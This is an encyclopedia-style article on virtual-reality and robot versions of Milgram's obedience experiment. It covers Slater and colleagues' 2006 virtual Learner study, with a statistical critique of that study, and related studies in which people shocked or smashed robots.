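# Virtual-reality versions of Milgram's obedience experiment with a victim known to be fictional

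## Milgram's experiment and the reason for a virtual victim

In virtual-reality versions of the Milgram experiment, a volunteer follows an experimenter's instructions to give pretend electric shocks to a computer-generated character. The volunteer knows throughout that neither the character nor the shocks are real. Researchers have run such studies since 2006, adapting experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram carried out at Yale University between August 1961 and May 1962. Milgram's volunteers thought they were shocking another human being. He wanted to know how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when someone in authority told them to, and many continued to the highest shock level on the equipment.

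In both designs, the volunteer is the Teacher, who reads out a memory test and presses the shock button. The supposed victim is the Learner, who is an actor in Milgram's laboratory and a computer character in the virtual versions. Full obedience means giving every shock in the series, and withdrawal means stopping before the last one.

### The procedure

Milgram described the first published version of the experiment in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). He recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding towns, paid them $4.50 each, and told them the study was about memory and learning. Each man met what appeared to be a second volunteer, a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant who was Milgram's accomplice. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, said that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning. The two men then drew slips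 from a hat to decide who would teach and who would learn. Milgram had written "Teacher" on both slips, so the accomplice always became the Learner.

In an adjoining room, the experimenter strapped the Learner into a chair, attached an electrode to his wrist, and said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage. The Teacher returned to the main room and sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The Teacher received a 45-volt sample shock, the only real shock of the session, which made the machine more convincing.

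The Teacher read out a list of word pairs, such as "blue box" and "wild duck", then tested the Learner by giving the first word of a pair with four possible partners. The Learner pressed a switch to choose one. His answers followed a script with about three errors for every correct reply. After each error, the Teacher had to announce the voltage and give the shock, moving one switch higher each time.

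If the Teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four fixed prods in order. He first said "Please continue", then that the experiment required the Teacher to continue, then that it was absolutely essential to continue, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the Teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. The experimenter made no threats, and the Teacher kept his payment whatever he did.

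The Learner's protests changed between versions. In the 1963 paper, he did not speak. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then stopped answering, and the experimenter told the Teacher to count silence as an error. The spoken protests that most people associate with the experiment come from the next version, which Milgram described in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*. In that version, the Learner grunted at 75 volts, complained at 120, and demanded at 150 that the experimenter let him out. By 270 volts he was screaming. At 300 he refused to give any more answers, and after 330 he fell silent.

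Milgram later added the Learner's protests, which he had not planned, because in his pilot studies the Learner made no sound and virtually every Teacher went to the end of the board without much trouble, despite the voltage labels. This matters for later versions of the experiment because a Learner who never complains gives the Teacher very little reason to disobey.

### How many Teachers obeyed

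In the 1963 paper, 26 of the 40 men gave every shock, a rate of 65%. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts. Writers often quote the 65% alongside the Learner's screams, although he never screamed in that version. The mismatch is harmless because the rate was nearly the same in versions where he protested aloud. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) tabulated all 23 versions of the experiment in *Meta-Milgram*, and list full obedience from 25 of 40 Teachers when the Learner protested aloud and from 26 of 40 in a later version where he also complained of heart trouble.

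This result was unexpected. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would go to the end, and a group of psychiatrists predicted about one in a thousand. When Milgram described the experiment to 110 people and asked what they themselves would do, all of them expected to stop.

Most of the obedient Teachers were visibly tense. Milgram recorded sweating, trembling, stuttering and groaning, and 14 of the 40 men had fits of nervous laughter. One man convulsed so violently that the experimenter halted the session. Asked afterwards how painful the last shocks had been for the Learner, the Teachers rated them 13.42 on average, on a scale that ended at 14. Milgram took the tension as evidence that the situation was real to them, though later researchers have doubted how many of his participants were fully deceived.

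Obedience fell when Milgram brought the Learner closer. He compared four versions, with 40 Teachers in each:

| Version | What the Teacher perceived of the Learner | Full obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Pounding on the wall at 300 and 315 volts | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Voice feedback | Protests and screams through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Proximity | The Learner seen and heard in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
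| Touch | As in Proximity, but from 150 volts the Teacher had to force the Learner's hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Most of the fall in the number who finished comes between the second row and the third, when the Learner moves into the Teacher's room. Adding a voice through the wall made almost no difference.

Milgram offered several explanations. A Teacher who only hears of the suffering knows about it "in a conceptual sense", much as a bomber crew knows what its bombs do, whereas seeing a man in pain triggers an emotional response. A visible victim is also harder to put out of mind, and he can look back at the Teacher, who may feel ashamed. Without a wall between them, the victim is also a potential ally for the Teacher against the experimenter. Comparing the four versions cannot show which of these explanations is right, because several things change at once between versions.

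Another weakness of the comparison is that Milgram ran the versions one after another and compared them later, so something other than distance may have differed between them. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb raised this point in Medical Xpress (2024) when he explained why his team had wanted to vary distance within a single experiment. Haslam and colleagues pooled 740 participants from 21 versions and found that closeness to the Learner was one of eight factors that influenced full obedience. Pooling gives a larger sample, but it doesn't change the fact that Milgram ran the versions at different times. Distance probably did affect obedience, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

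### Why nobody can run it again in full

The psychologist Diana Baumrind soon objected to the experiment on ethical grounds. In *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (Baumrind, 1964), she argued that a participant has the right to expect some concern for his welfare from the psychologist he is dealing with, and she quoted Milgram's own descriptions of trembling and groaning men against him. The Open University's *The case against Milgram* describes the rest of her argument. She thought anxiety at that level was reason enough to halt a session, and in her view a volunteer's initial consent did not release the researcher from responsibility for what followed. Medical research may sometimes have to harm people because there is no other way to get a life-saving result, but she did not think social psychology could claim as much. Milgram had used the Nazi death camps to explain why his work mattered,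 but she saw few parallels between them and the laboratory.

Two features of the procedure made matters worse. The Teachers had agreed to a memory study, so they had never consented to the experiment they were actually in. And the fourth prod told them that they had no choice, which is hard to square with a participant's right to leave. (Fourteen of the 40 left anyway.)

Milgram defended the experiment by pointing out that he had introduced each Teacher to the unharmed Learner afterwards and explained the deception. He also surveyed his former participants, and 84% of those who replied were glad or very glad to have taken part. Their replies are some evidence against lasting harm, but they do not answer the complaint about consent, because people can be glad afterwards about something they had not agreed to.

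Even a more careful researcher could not have removed the deception or the distress. Milgram needed Teachers who believed the shocks were real, and he took their distress as a sign that they did. Elms (2009), Milgram's former research assistant, wrote that ethics boards at American institutions had discouraged or prevented other researchers from repeating the work, and that no one in the United States had published a close replication for several decades.

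Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University ended the gap with a 2009 replication that stopped at 150 volts, when the Learner first loudly demands to be released. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, he chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past it had continued to the maximum. Burger found that 70% of his participants were willing to go past it, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s. If the 79% rate still held, about 55% of his participants would have finished the series, but he could not test this extrapolation.

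Other substitutes have different drawbacks. In role-play, participants know that the shocks are fake and act as they think they would if the shocks were real, so they may make the same errors of self-prediction as Milgram's 110 respondents. Some researchers have instead trained professional actors to play the Teacher as a character and let the scene run to its end. Virtual reality keeps an ordinary volunteer as the Teacher but uses a Learner that the volunteer knows is artificial.

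### Immersive virtual reality and presence

Parsons, Gaggioli and Riva (2017), in *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, define virtual reality as a computer-generated environment that a person can perceive and act in much as they would in a physical place. A system is immersive to the degree that it replaces the sights and sounds of the real surroundings with computer-generated ones. A headset does this with displays that cover the eyes, and a Cave does it with a small room whose walls are projection screens. A video game on an ordinary monitor is not immersive in this sense because the rest of the room stays in view.

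For *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a Cave with three upright screens, each three metres wide, and a fourth image on the floor. Participants wore shutter glasses that showed each eye a different image, which the brain combines into one scene with depth. A head tracker measured the position and direction of the participant's head, and the computer redrew the scene from the new viewpoint with each movement. When the person leaned to one side, near objects slid across far ones, as they would in a real room. A character in a Cave therefore appears life-sized and in a definite place a few feet away, which is similar to the arrangement in which Milgram's obedience rate dropped to 40%.

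The virtual Learner is a computer program with recorded speech. Unlike some virtual characters, it has no human operator, so the Teacher has no hidden person to worry about.

Researchers call the effect of virtual-reality systems on people "presence". Parsons and colleagues define it as the subjective feeling of "being there", while Slater and colleagues define it as the tendency to respond to virtual events and situations as if they were real. Slater's definition is more useful for an obedience experiment, because an observer can time a Teacher's hesitation or record a heartbeat without asking about feelings. However, presence defined this way cannot also explain why people respond as if the scene were real, so that explanation has to come from something else.

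### What the virtual victim takes away

An experimenter who uses a virtual Learner can tell participants the truth from the start. Slater and colleagues deceived no one about the Learner or the shocks, and told participants that they could leave whenever they liked. But participants who know the truth don't believe they are hurting someone, and the whole conflict in Milgram's laboratory depended on that belief. Slater and colleagues recognized that participants had no obvious reason to stop, since they had agreed to take part, would be paid, and heard objections from nobody real. A Teacher who gives a computer character every shock in the series may simply have concluded, correctly, that there was no reason to stop. Better technology would not solve this problem because, as Slater and colleagues point out, the ethical problem would return if participants could no longer tell the virtual scene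 from reality.

How to interpret this depends on the difference between an act and a disposition. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Fragility is the textbook example. A glass that tends to break when struck is fragile even on days when nobody strikes it. Milgram ended his 1963 paper with two dispositions that he thought were in conflict, one not to harm other people and one to obey legitimate authority.

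A single act is weak evidence of a person's disposition, because different dispositions can produce the same act. A man who presses the 450-volt switch might be obedient or cruel. To find out which, Milgram had to change the situation. In a version described in his article *The Perils of Obedience*, Teachers could choose any shock level. The average was under 60 volts, and 38 of the 40 never went beyond 150. Cruel people would presumably have chosen higher levels, so most Teachers who gave severe shocks did so because they were ordered to.

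The virtual experiment also changes the situation, and it is hard to say whether it is still a situation of the same kind. If a Teacher stops because she is disposed not to hurt anyone she believes can suffer, a computer character never triggers that disposition, and her conduct in the Cave is no guide to her conduct elsewhere. But if she recoils from the sight and sound of someone in pain, whatever she believes about them, the character may trigger the same disposition that would stop her from shocking a person.

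Milgram's closeness series gives the second possibility some support. His Teachers were supposed to believe in the shocks in all four versions, yet full obedience fell by more than half as the Learner became easier to see and finally to touch. So perception seems to have an effect of its own, beyond that of belief. But Milgram never tested whether perception has an effect when Teachers don't believe in the shocks, as in the virtual experiments.

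## The 2006 experiment: stress, hesitation and withdrawal

In the summer of 2005, Slater and colleagues ran an experiment in their Cave at University College London to find out whether the protests of a virtual woman would make volunteers stressed, or even make them leave. They were not trying to measure obedience. They predicted more stress among people who could see and hear her than among people who only exchanged text with her.

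The study therefore had two conditions. In the Visible condition, 23 participants saw and heard the Learner throughout, and she protested. In the Hidden condition, 11 participants met her for a few seconds before a partition closed. After that, her answers appeared as text, and she never protested. The participants were staff and students who responded to campus posters and emails. Their average age was 29, and ten of the 34 were women.

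### A session in the Cave

The experimenters behaved very seriously and introduced one of themselves as a professor. They told participants that the virtual Learner had memorised some word pairs imperfectly, and that they were testing whether "the infliction of discomfort motivates her" to remember better. Nobody questioned this explanation, but it was false, because the researchers had fixed her mistakes in advance. Participants knew that the Learner wasn't real, but they learned the purpose of the study only at the end.

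Participants were reminded several times, in writing and aloud, that they were free to leave. According to *The Ethics of Virtual Milgram at the Royal Society* (Slater, 2009), they were also warned that the session might be stressful.

Each participant put on the shutter glasses and head tracker, along with electrodes on two fingers and the chest, and sat at a desk with a shock machine. The partition stayed shut for five minutes while the equipment recorded resting levels. The experimenter then came in and sat beside the participant, slightly behind, and the partition opened to show a virtual woman of about 30 sitting behind a window. She breathed, moved her eyes and looked at the participant. Slater and colleagues concede that nobody could have confused her with a real person.

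The memory test followed Milgram's pattern, with the correct word displayed to the participant in capitals. After a wrong answer, the participant turned a dial up one step and pressed a button, which set off an electric buzz. Slater and colleagues count 32 sets of words, including some repetitions, and 20 of them ended in an error and a shock. They also call questions 28 and 29 the last two, and do not explain the discrepancy. The test took about ten minutes, and the errors became more frequent as it went on.

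In the Visible condition, the Learner showed more discomfort as the shocks went up, and at one point complained that she had "never agreed to this". After question 11 she gave no answer and shouted "Stop the experiment!" The participants had instructions to treat silence as an error, and the experimenter reminded them of this. "Don't listen to him, I don't want to continue!" she replied. The participants said "Incorrect" at once and gave her the sixth shock. The Hidden condition had the same silence and reminder, but no outburst.

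At question 28, the virtual woman stared at the participant and said nothing. At the nineteenth shock, her head fell forward and she did not respond again. At question 29, the participant had to decide whether to give the last shock to a woman who appeared unconscious.

Many participants turned to the experimenter during the victim's protests and asked what they should do. He told them that they could stop whenever they wanted, that "it is best for the experiment that you continue", and then repeated that they could stop. Slater later wrote that the experimenter never tried to persuade anyone to go on against their inclination. Telling participants it was best to continue was still a small push, though much gentler than Milgram's prods.

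After the test, the partition closed, the participant rested for another five minutes, and the experimenter returned to interview them. The Learner then appeared again and said, "Nothing happened, I'm fine." Outside the Cave, the researchers explained the purpose of the study, described Milgram's experiments and checked the participant for ill effects.

The university's ethics committee had discussed and approved the full design, but two audience members still raised ethical objections when Slater described the study at the Royal Society in 2009. He answered that the participants were adults who knew that they might find the session stressful and could leave, and that people choose more stressful things for fun, such as horror films and dangerous sports. This is a fair answer to Baumrind's complaint about consent, but the participants were still put under stress, and the researchers needed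 that stress because it was one of the things they had set out to find. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, still include ethical risks among the criticisms of research that uses virtual moral situations.

### Stopping, and wanting to stop

All 11 Hidden participants gave all 20 shocks. Of the 23 Visible participants, 17 gave all 20 and six withdrew. Three of the six stopped after the nineteenth shock, when the Learner had slumped forward, and the others stopped after 18, 16 and 9 shocks. Some accounts give different figures. Jarrett (2006), in *Classic 1960's obediency experiment reproduced in virtual reality*, wrote that one Hidden participant stopped early, but that participant only wanted to stop and still gave all 20 shocks.

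Slater and colleagues call the withdrawals a clear behavioural difference between the groups, but the difference is less clear than it looks, and they do not report a significance test for it.

Fisher's exact test, which suits numbers this small, counts the ways the six withdrawals could have been split between the groups. If the condition made no difference, the same six people would have left whichever group they were in. All six are in the Visible group in 100,947 of the 1,344,904 ways to pick six people out of 34, so the chance of that split is about 7.5%. A two-sided test also counts splits in the opposite direction that are at least as improbable, which here are those with four or more of the six in the Hidden group. These add another 7%, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.15. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference significant.

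The Learner's protests may still have affected withdrawal. The Hidden group was so small that, even if nobody left it, eight of the 23 Visible participants would have had to withdraw for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The withdrawals suggest an effect, but they can't support the study's conclusion without the other measures.

Six of the 23 participants withdrew, a far higher rate than in the team's earlier work. Slater and colleagues had been running virtual-reality experiments since the early 1990s, with hundreds of participants who were all free to leave. Only about five had left, all because of simulator sickness, the nausea that virtual reality can cause. Something about this session therefore probably drove people out. But the earlier experiments did not ask anyone to hurt a character, so the comparison cannot show which part of the session was responsible.

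After the final rest period, the experimenter asked participants whether they had ever wanted to stop before the end. Anyone who had stopped counted as a yes. This gave 12 of 23 in the Visible condition and 1 of 11 in the Hidden condition. Everyone who had wanted to stop attributed this to negative feelings about what was happening. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.024 for the difference between conditions. Slater and colleagues used logistic regression and got 0.0097.

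Five of the 12 said they knew Milgram's study well. People who know it also know that refusing is the admirable thing to do, and they may behave or answer accordingly. Slater and colleagues found that knowledge of Milgram had no significant effect on whether people wanted to stop (p = 0.22), but with only 34 participants, such a test can easily miss a real effect. If all five would otherwise have answered no, the comparison would be 7 of 23 against 1 of 11, and the p-value would rise to about 0.23. That assumption is surely too harsh, because some of the five would probably have wanted to stop anyway, but it shows that the result depends on a handful of people's answers.

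The researchers also excluded four participants after collecting their data. One, in the Hidden condition, had not understood the task. The other three were in the Visible condition. One of them knew Milgram's experiment well and had decided before she began that she would leave early, and another had overstated his age. The third had stopped after only five shocks, and Slater and colleagues give no further reason for excluding this person.

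Excluding the participant who left after five shocks is puzzling, because the Learner first shouts for the experiment to stop just before the sixth. That participant may have been responding to her in the way the researchers were looking for. The exclusion weakened the evidence for a difference in withdrawal. Including this person would make the count 7 of 24 against 0 of 11, and the two-sided p-value would fall from about 0.15 to about 0.07.

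### Waiting for a silent Learner

The clearest difference in behaviour came when the Learner stopped answering. The researchers timed the wait between the end of the participant's question and the word "Incorrect", which meant a shock was coming. At question 28, the median wait was 23 seconds in the Visible condition and 7 seconds in the Hidden condition. The longest Visible wait was 78 seconds, and no Hidden participant waited more than 13. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0004).

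The difference was smaller at question 29, with medians of 13 and 8 seconds (p = 0.0175). Three Visible participants had withdrawn by then instead of giving the last shock. If they were among the more hesitant, their absence would have shortened the group's typical wait.

When the Learner didn't answer question 28, eight Visible participants read the whole question again, and six did so at question 29. No Hidden participant repeated either question. One man called "Hello? Hello?" to the Learner, then turned to the experimenter and said, apparently worried, that she wasn't answering.

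Slater and colleagues argue that participants had no rational need to wait, since everyone knew the rule about silence and knew that the Learner was unreal. In their view, participants waited because they wanted to put off the shock and its consequences, which also makes the experience different from watching a film.

Some of the delay may have occurred simply because participants expected the Learner to speak, since the visible Learner sometimes paused and looked around before answering, as if she were thinking. Earlier in the session she had also asked participants to speak up, which gave them a practical reason to repeat a question. They would still have been treating her as a partner in a conversation, but not necessarily worrying about her. The man who called out does sound worried, but the length of a delay doesn't show whether a participant was worried or just waiting for an answer.

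Two Visible participants tried to help the Learner by stressing the correct word when they read out the choices, and later admitted that they had done so on purpose. Slater and colleagues describe such behaviour as anecdotal, and two people are too few to support a strong conclusion. The capitals could also lead a reader to stress the correct word unintentionally. For this reason, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, recorded participants' voices and added a control group with no Learner.

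The Visible participants also reacted to the Learner in other ways much as they might have reacted to a person. Some sounded increasingly frustrated with her mistakes, and some giggled at her protests, as Milgram's Teachers had. In the interviews, many said their own reactions had surprised them, and all of them reported negative feelings. For some, however, these feelings came from wondering what it would be like if the scene were real, so they were not always a direct response to the character.

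### Skin conductance

Stress makes people sweat, and sweat conducts electricity, so a device that passes a tiny current between two fingers can track how aroused someone is from moment to moment. It cannot identify the emotion, because excitement and fear both raise the reading.

The signal is noisy and differs a good deal from person to person, so Slater and colleagues first subtracted each person's average level during the opening rest period from all of that person's later readings. They then cut out a 20-second segment around every shock, from ten seconds before the button press to ten seconds after, lined the segments up at the press, and averaged them. Averaging tends to cancel random ups and downs and preserve anything that regularly happens around a shock. The Visible participants gave 440 shocks, but the researchers lost the time of one, which left 439 segments. The Hidden participants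 supplied another 220.

To test whether the bump in the averaged curve had arisen by chance, the researchers had a computer choose random moments from each participant's test, as many as the shocks that person had given, and average the segments around those moments. They repeated this 500 times. For the Visible group, the random averages clustered around 2.9 at their midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The real average at the moment of the shock was 3.2, more than four standard deviations higher. The random curves also sloped gently upwards throughout, whereas the real curve rose and fell around the shock.

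Participants were more aroused around the shocks than at other times, including those in the Hidden group, whose Learner never complained. Part of the response is probably just a reaction to the buzz, which Slater and colleagues think caused the peak just after the button press. Finding an effect of the Learner herself requires comparing the two groups.

The Visible group's average was significantly higher. At the moment of the shock, the p-value for the difference was 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is suspiciously small for a study of 34 people. The test compared 439 individual readings from the Visible group with 220 from the other group, but the 439 came from only 23 participants. Someone who sweats heavily contributes up to 20 high readings, and the test treats them as though they came from 20 different people. The researchers also shifted every segment to start at zero, which removed any difference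 in the groups' starting levels and left only the changes within the 20 seconds. The p-value was then about 0.001, but the repeated readings still make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Two other analyses avoid this problem. In one, the researchers compared the groups separately at each shock, using a single reading per person. The groups did not differ on the early shocks, when the Learner showed little distress, but the Visible group had higher readings on later ones. With 20 separate tests, some differences could appear by chance, so no single result means much. The overall pattern is more persuasive because the gap appeared as her distress grew.

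In the other analysis, the researchers counted the peaks in each person's skin conductance from six seconds before a shock to two seconds after it. They adjusted for how often the person's readings peaked at rest, the number of shocks given, personality, and experience with computer games and programming. Participants in the visible condition had more peaks (p = 0.012) and larger ones (p = 0.025). The researchers chose the eight-second window after looking at the averaged curves, which makes it easier to find a difference. Even so, these p-values are a much better guide to the strength of the evidence than 10⁻²⁰.

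Both groups pressed the same button and heard the same buzz, so neither the movement nor the noise can explain the difference between them.

### Heart rate and self-reported arousal

Each participant also filled in a 24-item questionnaire about bodily signs such as trembling, sweating and a hot face, once before the session and once afterwards. The second time, they described how they had felt during the session. Higher scores mean that participants noticed more of these signs.

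| Measure | Visible (n = 23) | Hidden (n = 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean heart rate at rest | 70.2 beats per minute | 77.7 |
| Mean heart rate at the start of the test | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Mean heart rate at the end of the test | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Median questionnaire score before | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Median questionnaire score for the session | 14.8 | 17.4 |

Heart rates rose in both groups when the test began. They then kept rising in the Visible group and fell in the Hidden group, though the fall was not significant. Around the shocks, the Visible group's average heart rate rose and the time between beats varied less, a combination that indicates stress. The Hidden group showed no significant changes of this kind. Slater and colleagues conclude that the protesting Learner caused the difference.

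The Visible group's larger rise in heart rate calls for some caution, because the table shows that both groups ended the test at almost the same rate. The rise looks larger mainly because the Visible group started lower, and people whose hearts are already beating fast may have less room to speed up.

The questionnaire provides even weaker evidence. The Visible group's increase was significant (p = 0.013) and the Hidden group's was not (p = 0.28), but that does not show that the groups differed. A test on 11 people will often miss a change that a test on 23 would detect. The medians rose by about seven points in one group and five in the other, and the Hidden group reported more bodily signs both before and after. These results alone do not show that seeing the Learner made people feel more stressed.

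### How comparable the two groups were

The groups already differed at rest, at least on these measures, before the experiment had properly begun, which raises a concern about the design. All the participants were looking at the same closed partition during the first five minutes, so the Learner could not have caused one group's faster heart rate.

Slater and colleagues describe the assignment to conditions as "arbitrary" and do not say that it was random. Small groups often differ by chance even when assignment is random, and tests like Fisher's are used to calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Without random assignment, the groups may also differ for other reasons. If, say, people who came on certain days were more likely to end up in one condition, something about those days or those people could affect the results. The researchers found that the groups were similar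 in age and that their skin conductance at rest did not differ significantly. Those checks are reassuring about the skin measurements in particular, but they cannot rule out differences that nobody measured.

A more serious problem, which even perfect randomisation would not have fixed, is that the two conditions differed in several ways at once. The Visible Learner had a face and a voice, protested, and finally collapsed, none of which was true of the Hidden Learner. Any of these differences, or some combination of them, could have caused the stress and hesitation. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether protests in text would have affected the Hidden participants, or whether a voice without a body would have been enough.

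Slater and colleagues compare their result with Milgram's series of experiments on closeness to the victim. But even Milgram's Remote Learner pounded on the wall, and in his silent pilot studies nearly everyone went on to the last shock. The Hidden participants never heard a complaint, and they all gave all 20 shocks, as one would expect whether or not visibility matters.

To separate the effect of seeing the Learner from the effect of the Learner's protests, the researchers would have needed a visible Learner who did not protest. They briefly tried this in a pilot with three participants. One of them claimed to see signs of discomfort in the Learner, although the researchers had programmed none, and said that he felt uncomfortable about continuing.

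Slater and colleagues suggest that very slight cues may be enough to cause stress in some people. They may be right, but the participant may also have read pain into a neutral face because he knew he was supposed to be giving shocks. If so, his discomfort came at least as much from his idea of what he was doing as from anything on the screen. One man in a pilot of three is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, but his reaction is a reason not to assume that the protests alone caused the stress in the main experiment.

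### Why it was not a study of obedience

In the Visible group, 17 participants (74%) gave every shock, well above the 40% who finished when Milgram put the Learner in the same room. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues also describe the 2006 study as producing milder reactions and more obedience than Milgram's experiments. But the participants knew that nobody was being hurt and faced nothing like Milgram's pressure to continue, so the result does not measure how obedient they were or how obedient people had become by 2005. The Learner was also less insistent than Milgram's actor. One participant said that the Learner had not upset him very much because she did not scream at him, insult him or writhe in her chair.

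Slater and colleagues had not set out to study obedience, and they present their remarks about it as speculation. People may have continued because they had agreed to take part and wanted to keep their word, or because they took the experimenter's calm as a sign that everything was going to plan. Critics have raised similar possibilities about Milgram's own Teachers. Slater and colleagues reply that the motive does not really matter, since either way people continued an unpleasant task when they did not have to. They suggest that participants may have known implicitly that they were causing distress while knowing explicitly that they were not.

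Participants' motives matter for predicting what the same people would do to a real victim. Six of the 12 who had wanted to stop kept going anyway, and Slater later said that such participants invariably gave a reason like "because I kept reminding myself that it wasn't real". They dealt with their discomfort by recalling a fact that would no longer be true if the victim were real.

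## How the victim's visibility, ethnicity and human likeness change the response

The 2006 experiment could not show whether people were unsettled by the virtual woman's face, her voice or her protests. Other researchers have used different victims as the Learner, including a man on video, a talking robot and a cheap machine that crawls towards light.

### A victim on video

Dambrun and Vatiné (2010), in *Reopening the study of extreme social behaviors*, ran Milgram's procedure in an immersive video environment. They varied how visible the victim was, and whether he was North African or of the same origin as the participant. As in Milgram's laboratory, participants obeyed more when the victim was hidden than when they could see him. When he was hidden, they obeyed about as much as Milgram's participants had.

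In the 2006 experiment, all 11 people in the Hidden condition gave every shock. If 65% of people give every shock to a hidden victim, as in Milgram's 1963 paper, the chance that all 11 would do so is a little under 1%. A more likely explanation than luck is that the Hidden Learner never complained.

Participants reported less anxiety and distress when the victim was North African than when he shared their origin. Dambrun and Vatiné attribute this to racial dehumanisation, in which people see members of another group as less than fully human. A milder explanation is that people feel more for someone who resembles them, without thinking any less of others. Lower distress also does not necessarily mean that participants will give more shocks. Participants had no obvious reason to think the shocks were more real for one victim than for the other, so a difference in belief probably does not explain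 the difference in distress.

The more obedient participants denied responsibility and attributed it to both the victim and the experimenter. People don't usually blame others for an act they consider harmless, so some of these participants may have felt they had done something wrong. However, asking people who was responsible can also lead them to answer as if the story were true.

Participants' state anger and right-wing authoritarianism both predicted how far they obeyed. State anger is anger at the time, as opposed to a generally quick temper. *Neuroanatomical correlates of system-justifying ideologies* describes right-wing authoritarianism as a cluster of three traits: submission to authority, authoritarian aggression and conventionalism. Authoritarianism should predict obedience if the participants were really responding to authority. The link with anger is harder to interpret, because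 following unpleasant orders could itself make a person angry.

A man on video is more convincing than the virtual woman of 2006 because he has a real human face and voice. But a recording cannot respond to the participant the way a computer-animated character can, for example by turning to look at them.

Video also leaves it unclear whether anyone is being hurt. A man in pain on a screen could be an actor or a real victim in another room, whereas an animated woman is obviously not a person. The study's victim was openly fictional only to the extent that participants knew he was acting. Even those who knew would have been looking at a human being, so the 2006 experiment is better evidence of how people treat a victim who does not exist.

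### A robot in the Learner's place

In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) used a robot as the Learner at the Technical University of Eindhoven. They wanted to find the limits of the theory that people treat computers socially. Apart from the robot, they copied Milgram's Proximity version as closely as they could, with the Learner in the same room as the Teacher.

The robot sat on a table in front of the participant, and cables connected it to the shock console. It could show emotions on its face and shake its arms, and its movements grew stronger as the voltage rose. A synthetic voice from a loudspeaker said things like "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage."

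The experimenter told participants that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. They had to shock it after every mistake, raising the shock by 15 volts each time, even if the robot refused to continue. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on, up to three times.

All 20 participants in Bartneck and colleagues' study with a robot victim went to 450 volts, compared with 16 of 40 in Milgram's Proximity version. The 20 were students or employees of the university. The researchers concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other humans.

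A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test on the two counts gives a p-value of about two in a million. But the studies also differed in their participants and instructions. Milgram's Teachers were men from in and around New Haven in the early 1960s, while these participants worked or studied at a Dutch technical university four decades later. The experimenter also told them beforehand that the robot might refuse and that they should carry on regardless. This warning probably weakened the effect of the robot's pleas.

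Bartneck and colleagues write that the participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to keep them going. The only measurement they report is the voltage of the last shock, so their data don't show how many people hesitated or for how long. Although all 20 participants obeyed, some people might still refuse. If 14% of people would refuse, a sample of 20 would contain no refusers about one time in 20.

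The virtual woman of 2006 is a closer comparison for the Eindhoven robot than Milgram's actor, because participants knew that she was artificial too. Six of the 23 people in the Visible condition withdrew, compared with none of the 20 in Eindhoven (Fisher's test, p of about 0.02). *Exploring the Abuse of Robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) first gave the number who finished the virtual study as 17 of 20, then corrected it to 17 of 23 in a note. The difference in withdrawals could be due entirely to the experimenters' instructions, because the experimenter in London told hesitant participants that they could stop, while the one in Eindhoven pressed them to continue.

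### Orders to smash a robot

When every participant reaches the maximum, researchers cannot tell how much further people would have gone. Bartneck and Hu suspected such a ceiling effect in the shock study, so they gave 25 industrial design students a more extreme order, to kill a robot with a hammer.

The robot was a Crawling Microbug, a small, cheap machine that steers towards light. In the "smart" version, both light sensors were at full sensitivity. In the "stupid" version, the researchers turned one sensor down, which made the robot veer to one side. Each student guided a robot with a flashlight for three minutes, supposedly so that a computer could assess its intelligence. The computer always reported that the robot had not evolved far enough. The experimenter then handed over the hammer and said the student had to kill the robot immediately, or it might pass on its genes to the next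 generation.

The researchers had planned to stop if anyone refused three times in a row, but all 25 robots were damaged. The students hit the stupid robots about three times as often as the smart ones (p = 0.045). Bartneck and Hu speculate that the smart robots seemed more alive, but they are rightly cautious, because neither the number of broken pieces nor the level of destruction differed significantly between the two versions. A smart robot may also look more expensive, and a student who felt sorry for it might have struck one hard blow to get it over with.

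The students' comments are clearer evidence of reluctance. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," and another called the task inhumane. Almost everyone on the few usable recordings giggled or laughed towards the end, as some of Milgram's Teachers had. Bartneck and Hu also planned to time how long each student hesitated before the first blow, but a camera fault left two thirds of the sessions without sound.

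In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021), Riddoch and Cross asked people why they had agreed to a similar request. All but three participants had agreed to hit the robot, and 44 got up from their seats without protest, although participants also described negative feelings and reasons for not wanting to do it. Some said they were influenced by authority or thought that hitting the robot was necessary for the experiment. Others were curious how a "shatterproof" robot would break, or wanted to smash something. High compliance in these studies is therefore partly due to obedience and partly due to people wanting to do what they were asked.

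Seven people said they had thought nothing or felt no emotion when they heard the request. Riddoch and Cross suggest that some participants may have been embarrassed to admit they liked the robot. If so, interviews will miss some of the reluctance.

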